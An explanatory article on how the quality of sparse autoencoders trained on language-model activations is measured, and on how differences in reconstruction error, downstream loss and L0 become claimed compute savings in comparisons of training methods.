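# Quality measures in comparisons of sparse autoencoder training efficiency

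## Sparse autoencoders and the ways their quality is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, train SAEs because many of these directions match something a person can name, such as a language or a sentiment.

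Training SAEs takes a lot of compute. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, represents each word or word piece as 2,304 numbers, and an SAE with 65,536 dictionary entries for just one of its 26 layers has about 300 million weights. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million entries, trained at OpenAI on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. Researchers have since proposed training methods that need less compute, usually claiming that they achieve the same quality. The meaning of that claim depends on how quality is measured, and SAE researchers use the word for at least half a dozen different measurements.

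### Activations, and why researchers take them apart

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and they call its value at one layer for one token an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a probability for every possible next token.

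An activation usually can't be read directly, because a single number in the vector tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes as the idea that a network represents far more features than it has neurons by encoding them in overlapping directions of the same space. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are present at once. An SAE relies on this condition and looks for a large set of directions, of which each activation needs only a few.

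*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google's release of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, calls the learned directions "latents" and reserves "features" for the concepts that the model is supposed to represent. The distinction is useful because nobody knows in advance what the model's features are, and a latent may not correspond to one. The number of latents in the dictionary is the SAE's width.

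### Encoder, activation function, decoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers and computes a strength for each of $n$ latents, with $n$ much larger than $d$. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. In the ReLU version, which Gao and colleagues use as their baseline, the equations are

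$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $z$ holds the strengths, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary directions, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

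The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sum of the strengths multiplied by $\lambda$, and it pushes most of the strengths to zero. The L0 is the average number of latents above zero per token.

The TopK version drops the price and sets the number of active latents by hand:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

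TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and zeroes the rest, so L0 equals $k$. The decoder stays the same.

A toy example shows the difference. Suppose the activation is $(3, 4)$ and the dictionary holds three directions of length one, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The activation is exactly 5 times the last direction. An encoder that measures how far the activation points along each direction gives strengths 3, 4 and 5. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only the 5 and reconstructs the activation perfectly. ReLU keeps all three strengths and returns $(6, 8)$, twice the activation, until training changes the weights so that the two unneeded latents are inactive. Even then, the penalty on strengths shrinks the reconstruction. If only the correct latent is active, with strength $z$, the loss is $(5 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 5 - \lambda/2$. For $\lambda = 1$, the strength is 4.5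 and the reconstruction is ten percent too small. Gao and colleagues list avoiding this shrinkage among the advantages of TopK.

A third common version, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets any strength below it to zero. McDougall and colleagues use it, and so do He and colleagues.

### Reconstruction error and variance explained

The oldest way to grade an SAE is the quantity it minimizes. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$ over many tokens. On its own the number means little, since the typical size of an activation can differ between layers by orders of magnitude. Researchers therefore divide it by the error of a trivial competitor that always predicts the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

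$$\text{normalized MSE} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}, \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1 - \text{normalized MSE}$$

Many papers call the left-hand quantity the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). An FVU of zero means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of one means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the mean (*Mind the Tail*, 2026).

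Suppose four tokens have the activations $(4, 0)$, $(0, 4)$, $(-4, 0)$ and $(0, -4)$. Their mean is $(0, 0)$, so predicting the mean gives a squared error of 16 on each. An SAE that reconstructs each activation in the right direction, but with length 3.6 instead of 4, has a squared error of 0.16 on each. Its MSE is 0.16, its normalized MSE is 0.01 and its variance explained is 0.99.

Variance explained and normalized MSE carry the same information, but an improvement can look much smaller in variance explained. A rise in variance explained from 0.98 to 0.99 looks like one percent, but it halves the remaining error, because normalized MSE falls from 0.02 to 0.01. A rise from 0.80 to 0.81 removes only a twentieth of the error. Two training methods that look practically tied near the top of a chart of variance explained may therefore differ by a factor of two in error.

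Error formulas also differ in whether they square the norms and where they take the average. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a paper on SAEs with fewer parameters, uses $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2 / \lVert x \rVert_2$ without the square, which gives the SAE in the example an error of 0.1 instead of 0.01. *PSA*, a forum notice, warned that people use different definitions of variance explained under one name. The formula above sums the errors and the variances over all tokens and divides once, which matches the textbook $R^2$. SAELens, an open-source SAE library, computes a ratio for each token and then averages the ratios, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) does the same for each data point. For two tokens whose squared distances from the mean are 100 and 4, with a squared error of 1 on each, dividing once gives $2/104$, or about 0.02, while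 averaging the ratios gives 0.13. The same SAE therefore explains 98 or 87 percent of the variance, depending on the formula. The choice rarely matters within a paper that uses the same formula for every SAE, but between papers it can make a larger difference than the effect under discussion.

There is a deeper trouble with variance as a yardstick, which is that a few directions can own nearly all of it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten language models a single direction accounts for between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance. The cause is a handful of enormous values on certain tokens. If that direction's share is $w_1$, the total splits into

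$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_1 + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost exactly, so the first term on the right side nearly vanishes, and every other error is multiplied by $1 - w_1$ in the total. On Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. This result is hard to reconcile with the interpretation in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that an explained variance close to 1 indicates that the SAE has kept nearly all the information in the original vectors.

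This is less of a problem when comparing two training methods on the same layer, because $w_1$ is the same for both SAEs. If one has half the normalized MSE of the other, it also has about half the error outside the dominant direction, so the ranking doesn't change. But large improvements can look tiny. On that Qwen layer, a rise of 0.01 percentage points in explained variance would cut the unexplained share of the variance outside the dominant direction from 33 percent to about 24 percent.

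### Splicing the reconstruction back into the model

MSE weights errors in all directions equally, but some directions greatly affect the language model's next-token prediction and others hardly affect it. To test how reconstruction errors affect prediction, researchers use a method called splicing, in which they run the model on ordinary text, replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and let the remaining layers continue from there.

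The simplest reading of the result is the change in cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. The increase after splicing is

$$\Delta\text{CE} = \text{CE}_{\hat{x}} - \text{CE}_{x}$$

Suppose the model gives three candidate tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and splicing in the SAE changes them to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the 0.5 token comes next, the loss rises by 0.22. If the 0.3 token comes next, the loss falls by 0.29, and the SAE seems to have improved the model even though it only disturbed the model's predictions. Such chance effects average out only over many tokens.

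Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence avoids the accident by comparing the whole distribution before splicing, $p$, with the one after, $\hat{p}$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, \hat{p}) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{\hat{p}(v)}$$

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.025 whichever token follows. It is never negative, and it is zero only when splicing leaves the model's predictions unchanged. If real text followed the model's own probabilities exactly, the average increase in cross-entropy would equal the KL divergence. The two measures differ to the extent that the model's probabilities differ from those of real text.

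Downstream loss and KL divergence track MSE less closely than one would hope. A forum post, *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, compared each SAE reconstruction with a random vector at the same distance from the original activation, so that both had the same MSE. At every layer, the SAE reconstruction raised the loss and KL divergence roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vector did. SAE errors apparently point in directions that affect the model's output more than random ones do. He et al. compared SAEs with target L0 values of 80 and 160 on Qwen3-1.7B and found that allowing more active latents barely changed variance explained but generally improved the downstream loss. The choice of measure can therefore affect whether a method looks worthwhile.

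Many papers rescale the downstream loss so that it runs from 0 to 1. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the standard public suite of SAE evaluations, define loss recovered as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ the loss after splicing and $H_0$ the loss when zeros replace the activation. With an original loss of 3.0, a loss of 11.0 under zeros and 3.2 with the SAE in place, the score is $7.8/8 = 0.975$. A better SAE that brings the loss to 3.1 scores 0.9875. As with variance explained, what remains below 1 has halved while the score has hardly stirred.

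For one model and one layer, loss recovered and $\Delta\text{CE}$ always rank SAEs identically, since the other two losses are constants. The choice of floor does affect the loss recovered scores, and replacing activations with zeros raises the loss so much that mediocre reconstructions score high. *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance*, another forum post, proposes using the mean activation as the floor instead. If the mean gave a loss of 8.0 in the example above, the score for the SAE with a loss of 3.2 would drop from 0.975 to 0.96.

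### Testing the latents themselves

The measures described so far assess the decoder's summed output. People who use SAEs look at the individual latents, which a separate group of measures is meant to assess.

Sparse probing uses labelled examples of a concept, for instance positive and negative product reviews. In the SAEBench procedure, the evaluator encodes each text with the SAE and averages each latent's strength over the tokens. The evaluator then picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, trains a simple linear classifier on those $k$ numbers, and measures its accuracy on new texts. The suite covers 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples each. Karvonen and colleagues concentrate on $k = 1$ because people would like each concept to be represented by a single latent. If one latent sorts 870 of 1,000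 test reviews correctly, the score for that task is 0.87. The same procedure applied to the raw numbers of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream scores 0.65.

Gao and colleagues had used a relative of this test with 61 datasets. They fitted a one-variable classifier to every latent and kept the lowest loss that any latent reached:

$$\min_{i,w,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\left[\, y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) + (1 - y) \log\left(1 - \sigma(w z_i + b)\right) \right]$$

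Here $y$ is the label, $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, and $\sigma$ is the function that maps any number to a probability. Lower values are better, unlike with the SAEBench score. They also acknowledged a weakness in the metric, since someone has to decide beforehand which concepts a good dictionary should contain.

Automated interpretability needs no list of concepts. A language model first sees passages on which a latent fires strongly and writes a short description. A language model acting as judge then gets the description and a shuffled set of fresh passages and guesses which ones make the latent fire. In SAEBench the set has 14 passages: 10 random ones, 2 on which the latent fires most strongly and 2 sampled in proportion to its strength. The score is the share of correct guesses, averaged over 1,000 latents. Suppose the latent doesn't fire on any of the random passages. A judge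 that finds the two strongest passages, misses the other two and wrongly picks one random passage gets 11 of 14 right, or 0.79. The useful part of the scale is narrow, because a judge that picks no passages at all would still get 10 of 14, or 0.71.

Descriptions can also be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method gave a high score to a description that predicts firing on every "stop", because the description covered every case where the latent fires and the method hardly penalized false positives. This problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

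Feature absorption is a failure with a measure of its own. Suppose an SAE has a latent for "starts with S" and one for the word "short". Whenever the "short" latent fires, the general one is redundant, and the SAE can save an active latent by folding the letter into the specific latent. The "starts with S" latent then works on most words and mysteriously fails on some. To quantify this, Karvonen and colleagues train an ordinary classifier to find the direction for each first letter and check which latents supply that direction on a given word. On words that show absorption,

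$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\text{contribution of absorbing latents}}{\text{contribution of absorbing latents} + \text{contribution of main latents}}$$

If the main latent supplies 1 unit and the absorbing latents supply 3, the score for that word is 0.75. Words without absorption score 0. SAEBench averages the scores over words and reports one minus that average, so a higher number is better.

Two further SAEBench scores test whether concepts are represented by separate latents by zeroing some of the latents. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has mixed up two concepts, such as profession and gender, and zeroes a few latents tied to the unwanted one. The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest possible gain. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, and a classifier trained without the spurious correlation reaches 0.95, the score is 0.4. Targeted probe perturbation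 zeroes the latents for one class and measures how much the accuracy of each class's classifier drops. The score is the drop for the targeted class minus the average drop for the other classes. If these drops are 0.20 and 0.03, the score is 0.17.

### Why none of these is the goal

Researchers want a dictionary whose latents are the features that the language model uses, but no list of those features exists to check against. In the blog post that launched *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) wrote that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is". A year later, McDougall and colleagues still found no consensus on a reliable metric.

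Good reconstruction is arguably necessary for a good SAE. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that an SAE that cannot rebuild the activations cannot be a complete basis for explaining them, and therefore uses reconstruction as a stand-in for completeness. But good reconstruction is not sufficient. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both illustrate this with an SAE of unlimited width that may use only one latent per token. Such an SAE can give every possible activation its own latent, which makes MSE zero and L0 1, but the dictionary is then just a lookup table, and we learn nothing from it about what the model represents.

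At the opposite extreme, an SAE can assign two latents to each of the $d$ numbers in the activation, one for positive values and one for negative values. For Gemma-2-2B, this SAE would have 4,608 latents, with up to 2,304 active at once, and would reconstruct the activation perfectly just by copying it. A reconstruction score can therefore be interpreted only alongside the SAE's width and L0. Gao and colleagues go further and call it unfair to compare MSE between SAEs of different widths, because each active latent in a wider SAE is selected from a larger dictionary, which makes low error easier to reach.

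SAEs with the same L0 and reconstruction error can still learn different dictionaries. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 several times from different random starting points and ranked the latents by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. Of the 50 most important latents in one run, only 6.4 percent on average had a counterpart in another. When they added a small penalty on the latents' strengths, the share rose to 94.9 percent. L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than one percent, so reconstruction error did not reveal the gain in reproducibility.

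The latent-level measures have different gaps. Sparse probing covers 35 tasks, while a dictionary may hold tens of thousands of latents. Automated interpretability rates latents one at a time, so a dictionary could score very well if each latent is readable, even if the latents together miss most of the activation.

### What papers report first

Papers usually report reconstruction and downstream loss first. Karvonen and colleagues observed in 2025 that papers proposing new SAE designs typically lead with the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, with interpretability results secondary or inconclusive, and most later papers fit this description. McDougall and colleagues name two primary measures of fidelity, the increase in the language model's loss and the fraction of variance unexplained. He and colleagues put downstream loss first and call variance explained a secondary metric. Among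 papers that propose new training methods, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) lists MSE first, and *Aligned Training* (2026) begins with variance explained and loss recovered at matched L0.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's release of SAEs for seven Qwen models, is an exception. Its training section gives the number of active latents and notes that very few latents are dead (never fire), but gives no reconstruction score. Instead, the paper presents applications as evidence of the SAEs' value, such as suppressing a Chinese-language latent to stop a model from switching to Chinese partway through an English answer.

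Comparisons of training efficiency usually measure quality by MSE, probably because training already computes it, it needs no labels, and its smooth curves make it easy to convert a gain in quality into a saving in compute. Probing scores are noisy and fall in a narrow range, so a real difference between two methods is hard to see. Running time does not explain the preference for MSE. On a single consumer graphics card, Karvonen and colleagues measured nine minutes per SAE for the reconstruction and loss measures, nine for automated interpretability, and three for sparse probing after fifteen minutes of setup.

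## How a difference in quality becomes a claimed saving in compute

A claim such as "the same quality for a fifth of the compute" depends on two measurements, one of quality and one of compute, which researchers usually count in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Two SAEs trained with different methods normally differ in both. To compare the methods, a researcher has to hold something equal, and the result can change greatly depending on what they choose.

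### Equal FLOPs, equal width, equal tokens or equal quality

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) compares Switch SAEs with a baseline in two ways. A Switch SAE consists of several SAEs, called experts, and a router that sends each activation to one of them. In the FLOP-matched comparison, each expert has 24,576 latents, as many as the baseline. A Switch SAE with eight experts therefore has 196,608 latents but does about as much arithmetic per token as the baseline. In the width-matched comparison, the experts have 24,576 latents in total, and a Switch SAE with $N$ experts does about $N$ times less arithmetic per token than the baseline.

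When SAEs are compared at equal FLOPs, the eight-expert SAE has eight times as many weights to store and eight times as many latents to interpret, so part of any drop in error may come from its larger dictionary. A comparison at equal width removes that difference but doesn't account for the compute saved. If the method that uses less compute comes out slightly worse, the reader has to guess how much more compute it would need to reach the same quality.

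The easiest way to match two SAEs is to train them on equal numbers of tokens, since both can use the same stream of activations. But wider SAEs take longer to converge. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed grows roughly as $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 and $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4, where $n$ is the width. An SAE with eight times as many latents therefore needs three and a half to four times as many tokens, so with a budget that is ample for the narrow SAE, the wide one may stop training too early. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) increased the data more slowly than this for Google's SAEs on the Gemma 2 models. They used 4 billion tokens at a width of 16,384 and 16 billion at about a million, or four times the data for 64 times the latents, where the GPT-2 exponent would suggest twelve times the data. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) models how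 the value of extra tokens depends on both the SAE's width and the diversity of the activations.

The remaining option is to hold quality equal and compare the compute. The result is the compute multiplier, the number of times more compute the baseline needs to reach the new method's score. If the new method B reaches some quality with compute $C_B$, and the baseline A needs $C_A$ to reach the same quality, then

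$$m = \frac{C_A}{C_B}$$

Researchers can't train a baseline to hit a given score exactly, so they train it at several budgets and interpolate. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a paper on optimizers for language models, draws straight lines between neighbouring baseline runs and extends the last line when the new method's score falls outside the measured range. The resulting compute multiplier is easy to quote and understand, but it doesn't show how small the underlying difference in quality was.

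### Why L0 has to stay fixed

Allowing more active latents lowers the error at almost no cost in compute, because a TopK encoder has to calculate the strength of every latent anyway before it can pick the largest. The joint law that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 shows how much this matters. For SAEs trained to convergence with width $n$ and $k$ active latents, the normalized MSE is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} + e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

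With 100,000 latents, the formula gives 0.43 at $k = 32$ and 0.38 at $k = 64$. At $k = 32$, the SAE would need about 374,000 latents to reach 0.38. Since the tokens needed also grow with width, compute to convergence rises as $n^{1.65}$, so training the wider SAE would take almost nine times as much compute. A paper could therefore claim a ninefold saving in compute for a method that only doubled L0.

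The right-hand term is a floor that depends on $k$. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes it as the variance that no dictionary can capture at a given L0. The floor is about 0.199 at $k = 32$ and about 0.188 at $k = 64$, so an SAE with 32 active latents cannot match the error of one with 64 that reaches 0.195, however much compute is used to train it. *The Geometric Wall* also notes that the law comes from a single layer, five sixths of the way through the model. The exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

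L0 can also change substantially while MSE barely changes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) mentions cases in which training for twice as long with half the latents changed MSE by less than 1 percent but cut L0 by 30 percent. Both runs use the same compute, because compute scales with the number of latents times the number of steps. A comparison based only on MSE and FLOPs would therefore rate the two SAEs as about equal, although one explains each activation with far fewer latents.

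TopK makes it easy to match L0. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, the sparsity penalty controls L0 only indirectly, so the usual method is to train several SAEs with different penalties and interpolate to a common L0.

### A shallow curve turns small differences into large multipliers

The best-known curve of SAE quality against compute is the one that Gao and colleagues fitted to TopK SAEs on GPT-4. They looked for the lowest normalized MSE they could reach at each compute budget, whether or not the SAE had converged, and found

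$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

Here $C$ is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The exponent is negative, so error falls towards a floor of 0.09 as compute rises.

At $C = 10^{-6}$, a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, the formula gives a normalized MSE of about 0.269. Doubling the compute lowers this to 0.259, less than 4 percent, and using ten times the compute lowers it to 0.237. Halving the part of the error above the floor would require $2^{1/0.084}$, or about 3,800, times the compute.

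Now run the conversion the other way. Suppose a new method at the same budget has an MSE lower than the baseline's by a fraction $\delta$. Solving the formula for the compute at which the baseline would get there gives

$$m = \left(1 - \delta\,\frac{L}{L - 0.09}\right)^{-1/0.084}$$

| Reduction in normalized MSE at $C = 10^{-6}$ | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 7.0 |
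| 20% | 71 |

The exponent $1/0.084$ is about 12, so the formula raises a modest ratio to the twelfth power. This is legitimate, because if the baseline really needs 2.5 times the compute to lower its error by 5 percent, a trick that achieves the same reduction without extra compute is worth having. But it also magnifies every flaw in the comparison. If random variation between training runs moves MSE by 1 percent, it moves the multiplier by 20 percent.

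Careless tuning of the baseline does more harm. Gao and colleagues report that batch size and gradient clipping (a cap on how far one step can change the weights) both had a substantial effect on the error at a given compute budget, but little effect on the error at convergence. A poor batch size could easily make the baseline's error 5 percent higher than a good one would, and the new method would then appear to give a 2.5-fold saving in compute that is due only to the baseline's batch size.

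Interpolating between baseline runs can also give the wrong saving. Suppose the baseline has runs only at compute levels of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, and the new method's error at $10^{-6}$ is 5 percent lower than the baseline's. On the baseline's true curve, the saving is a factor of 2.5. A straight line between the two runs, with compute on a linear scale, gives 4.8, because the true curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. Interpolating with compute on a logarithmic scale gives 2.7.

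The multiplier also varies with compute. On the GPT-4 curve, a 5 percent reduction in MSE corresponds to a multiplier of 2.3 at $C = 10^{-8}$ and 2.7 at $C = 10^{-5}$. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of compute and a single multiplier as one point on that function. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) notes that the gain can reasonably be defined as either the extra compute the old method needs to match the new one or the compute the new method saves in matching the old one. The two definitions give the same number only if the gain is the same at every scale. For a method whose MSE is 20 percent below the GPT-4 curve everywhere, the first gives 71 and the second 45 at $C = 10^{-6}$.

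### When the choice of measure cannot change the multiplier

Downstream loss and MSE have different units and different curves, so one might expect them to give different multipliers. Often they can't. Suppose that at a fixed L0 the increase in downstream loss $D$ depends only on the MSE $M$, through some rising function $g$ that is the same for both methods. By definition, the baseline with compute $C_A$ has the same MSE as the new method with compute $C_B$. Then

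$$D_A(C_A) = g(M_A(C_A)) = g(M_B(C_B)) = D_B(C_B)$$

The baseline therefore needs the same compute to match the new method's downstream loss as to match its MSE, so both measures give the same multiplier. The shape of $g$ doesn't affect the multiplier, though it can make the percentage improvements in the two measures very different.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each method in its lower half uses one unit of compute, and all the SAEs have the same L0.

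| SAE | Compute | Normalized MSE | Increase in downstream loss | Multiplier by MSE | Multiplier by downstream loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | | |
| Baseline | 2 | 0.28 | 0.17 | | |
| Baseline | 4 | 0.26 | 0.14 | | |
| Baseline | 8 | 0.24 | 0.11 | | |
| Method P | 1 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 4 | 4 |
| Method Q | 1 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 4 | 8 |
| Method R | 1 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 4 | 1 |

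Method P lowers MSE by 13 percent and the damage to the language model's performance by 30 percent. The baseline would need four times the compute to match either improvement, because P lies on the baseline's curve of downstream loss against MSE. Method Q's errors hurt the language model's performance less than baseline errors of the same size, so MSE understates Q's value. Method R improves reconstruction only in directions that don't affect the language model's output, so it shows a fourfold saving when measured by MSE but none when measured by downstream loss.

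Some pairs of measures, such as normalized MSE and variance explained, are related by definition, but the relation between MSE and downstream loss has to be found empirically. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law linking the two when they held L0 fixed and varied only the width, but it broke down when they changed the number of active latents after training. The relation also depends on the activation function, with TopK SAEs raising downstream loss less at a given MSE, and on where in the model the SAE sits. Lieberum and colleagues found a similar fraction of variance unexplained at all three kinds of site they studied, but SAEs on the residual stream consistently increased downstream loss more than those on the outputs of single attention or feed-forward layers.

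A trick that only reduces the compute needed for the same training, say by faster arithmetic, should get the same multiplier from either measure. Tricks that change what the SAE learns or which errors it makes warrant suspicion. The same logic applies to probing and interpretability scores, but no one has established such a clean curve between them and MSE, and a score that stops rising during training doesn't correspond to a single amount of compute.

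### Objections to reading quality from MSE

Gao and colleagues' objection to comparing MSE across widths also applies to their own compute curve. The best width grows with the compute budget, so the points along the curve belong to SAEs of different widths, and the team calls the approach "arguably unprincipled" for this reason. The wider SAE's advantage can be measured by the number of bits needed to specify which 32 latents are active, which is about 362 for an SAE with 32,768 latents and about 522 for one with 1,048,576.

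*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes how extra width could lower the loss without revealing many more features. Some features may vary continuously over a curved surface instead of lying along one direction. An SAE can tile such a surface with more and more latents, each of which lowers the loss slightly. If the loss keeps falling this way for long enough, the SAE uses its latents on a few common features and misses the rare ones. In one of the paper's simulations, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

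Whether real SAEs behave this way is unresolved. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial features that also varied in strength, as real ones probably do, the tiling stopped after about two latents per dimension. Gao and colleagues found that their measures of latent quality generally improved with width. The objection still applies to comparisons at equal FLOPs, in which one SAE is several times wider, and to any multiplier taken from a curve like the one for GPT-4, but not when both SAEs have the same width.

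Anthropic took a different approach from MSE at fixed L0. Its team scored SAEs by the loss they minimize in training,

$$\text{MSE} + 5 \cdot \text{L1}$$

where L1 is the sum of the latents' strengths. This folds sparsity into the score, so an SAE can't win by activating more latents for free. The catch is the 5, which sets the exchange rate between error and sparsity. Suppose one SAE has an error of 10 and an L1 of 3, and another has 14 and 2. With a coefficient of 5 the scores are 25 and 24, and the SAE with the larger error wins. With a coefficient of 2 they are 16 and 18, and it loses. The team warns that losses with different coefficients are not comparable and chooses the coefficient by how useful the resulting latents are.

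Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the combined loss to plan SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They found that the loss followed a power law in compute, and that the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. SAEs with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but the team had "little confidence" that the measure was optimal. They used these scaling laws to choose the number of steps for their largest SAE, and about 65 percent of its 34 million latents were dead at the end of training. A good combined loss evidently doesn't guarantee that an SAE uses its dictionary efficiently.

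### What counts as compute

Each training step of an SAE has six large computations: the forward passes of the encoder and the decoder, and the gradients for the encoder weights, the decoder weights, the latents' strengths and the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$. If the hardware treats every latent as active, each computation takes about $2nd$ FLOPs per token, one multiplication and one addition for each of the $nd$ weights in a matrix. The total is $12nd$, the formula Mudide and colleagues use. For an SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, where $d$ is 2,304, this is 1.8 billion FLOPs per token.

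Most of the arithmetic in a dense training step multiplies by zero. Gao and colleagues wrote sparse kernels, GPU routines that skip the inactive latents, for everything except the encoder's forward pass, which still has to compute every latent. In the sparse limit, the kernels cut training compute by a factor of six, to 0.3 billion FLOPs per token for the SAE above. The choice of baseline code therefore affects how much compute a trick appears to save. Halving the compute for the encoder's forward pass saves 8 percent of a dense training step and 50 percent of a sparse one.

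The language model has to produce activations before the SAE can train on them. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on the model family, the 2B model has 2.02 billion parameters outside its embeddings. A forward pass takes about two FLOPs per parameter per token. To collect activations after 13 of the 26 layers, the pass can stop there, so it takes about 2 billion FLOPs per token. Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs of this width on 8 billion tokens, which gives the following budget.

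| Item | FLOPs per token | FLOPs for 8 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SAE training, all dense | $1.8 \times 10^9$ | $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ |
| SAE training, ideal sparse kernels | $0.3 \times 10^9$ | $0.24 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Collecting activations after layer 13 | $2.0 \times 10^9$ | $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ |

Collecting the activations takes more compute than training the SAE on them, even without sparse kernels. If a new method cuts the SAE's own arithmetic by a factor of ten, the total compute for one dense SAE falls by a factor of only 1.7, and with sparse kernels by 1.13. A method that needs half as many tokens halves the compute for both collection and training. A multiplier that counts only the SAE's FLOPs is the same whether a method halves the tokens or the arithmetic per token.

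If ten SAEs train on the same activations, each one's share of the collection compute drops to 0.2 billion FLOPs per token, and the tenfold trick cuts the dense total by a factor of about 5. This is why large projects save activations to disk. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes, and they estimate that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. For the single SAE in the table, 8 billion activations at 32-bit precision would fill 67 tebibytes. Academic groups rarely have that much storage. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, instead generated activations during training. This works on a single A100 GPU, but the language model must be rerun when SAEs of different widths train at the same place in the model.

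Memory can limit training before arithmetic does, and FLOP counts don't measure memory use. The weights of the 65,536-latent SAE take up 1.2 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, and the gradient and the optimizer's two running averages bring the total to 4.8 gigabytes. With the batches of 131,072 tokens that Gao and colleagues used, storing the strengths of all latents before the TopK step would take another 34 gigabytes.

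Wall-clock time includes every part of training, but it depends on the implementation as well as the method. Gao and colleagues found that, at the largest scales, a naive implementation of the same method can be ten times slower than their optimized one. For small SAEs, Lieberum and colleagues observed that moving activations onto the chip can take longer than the training step itself, in which case reducing the arithmetic saves no time.

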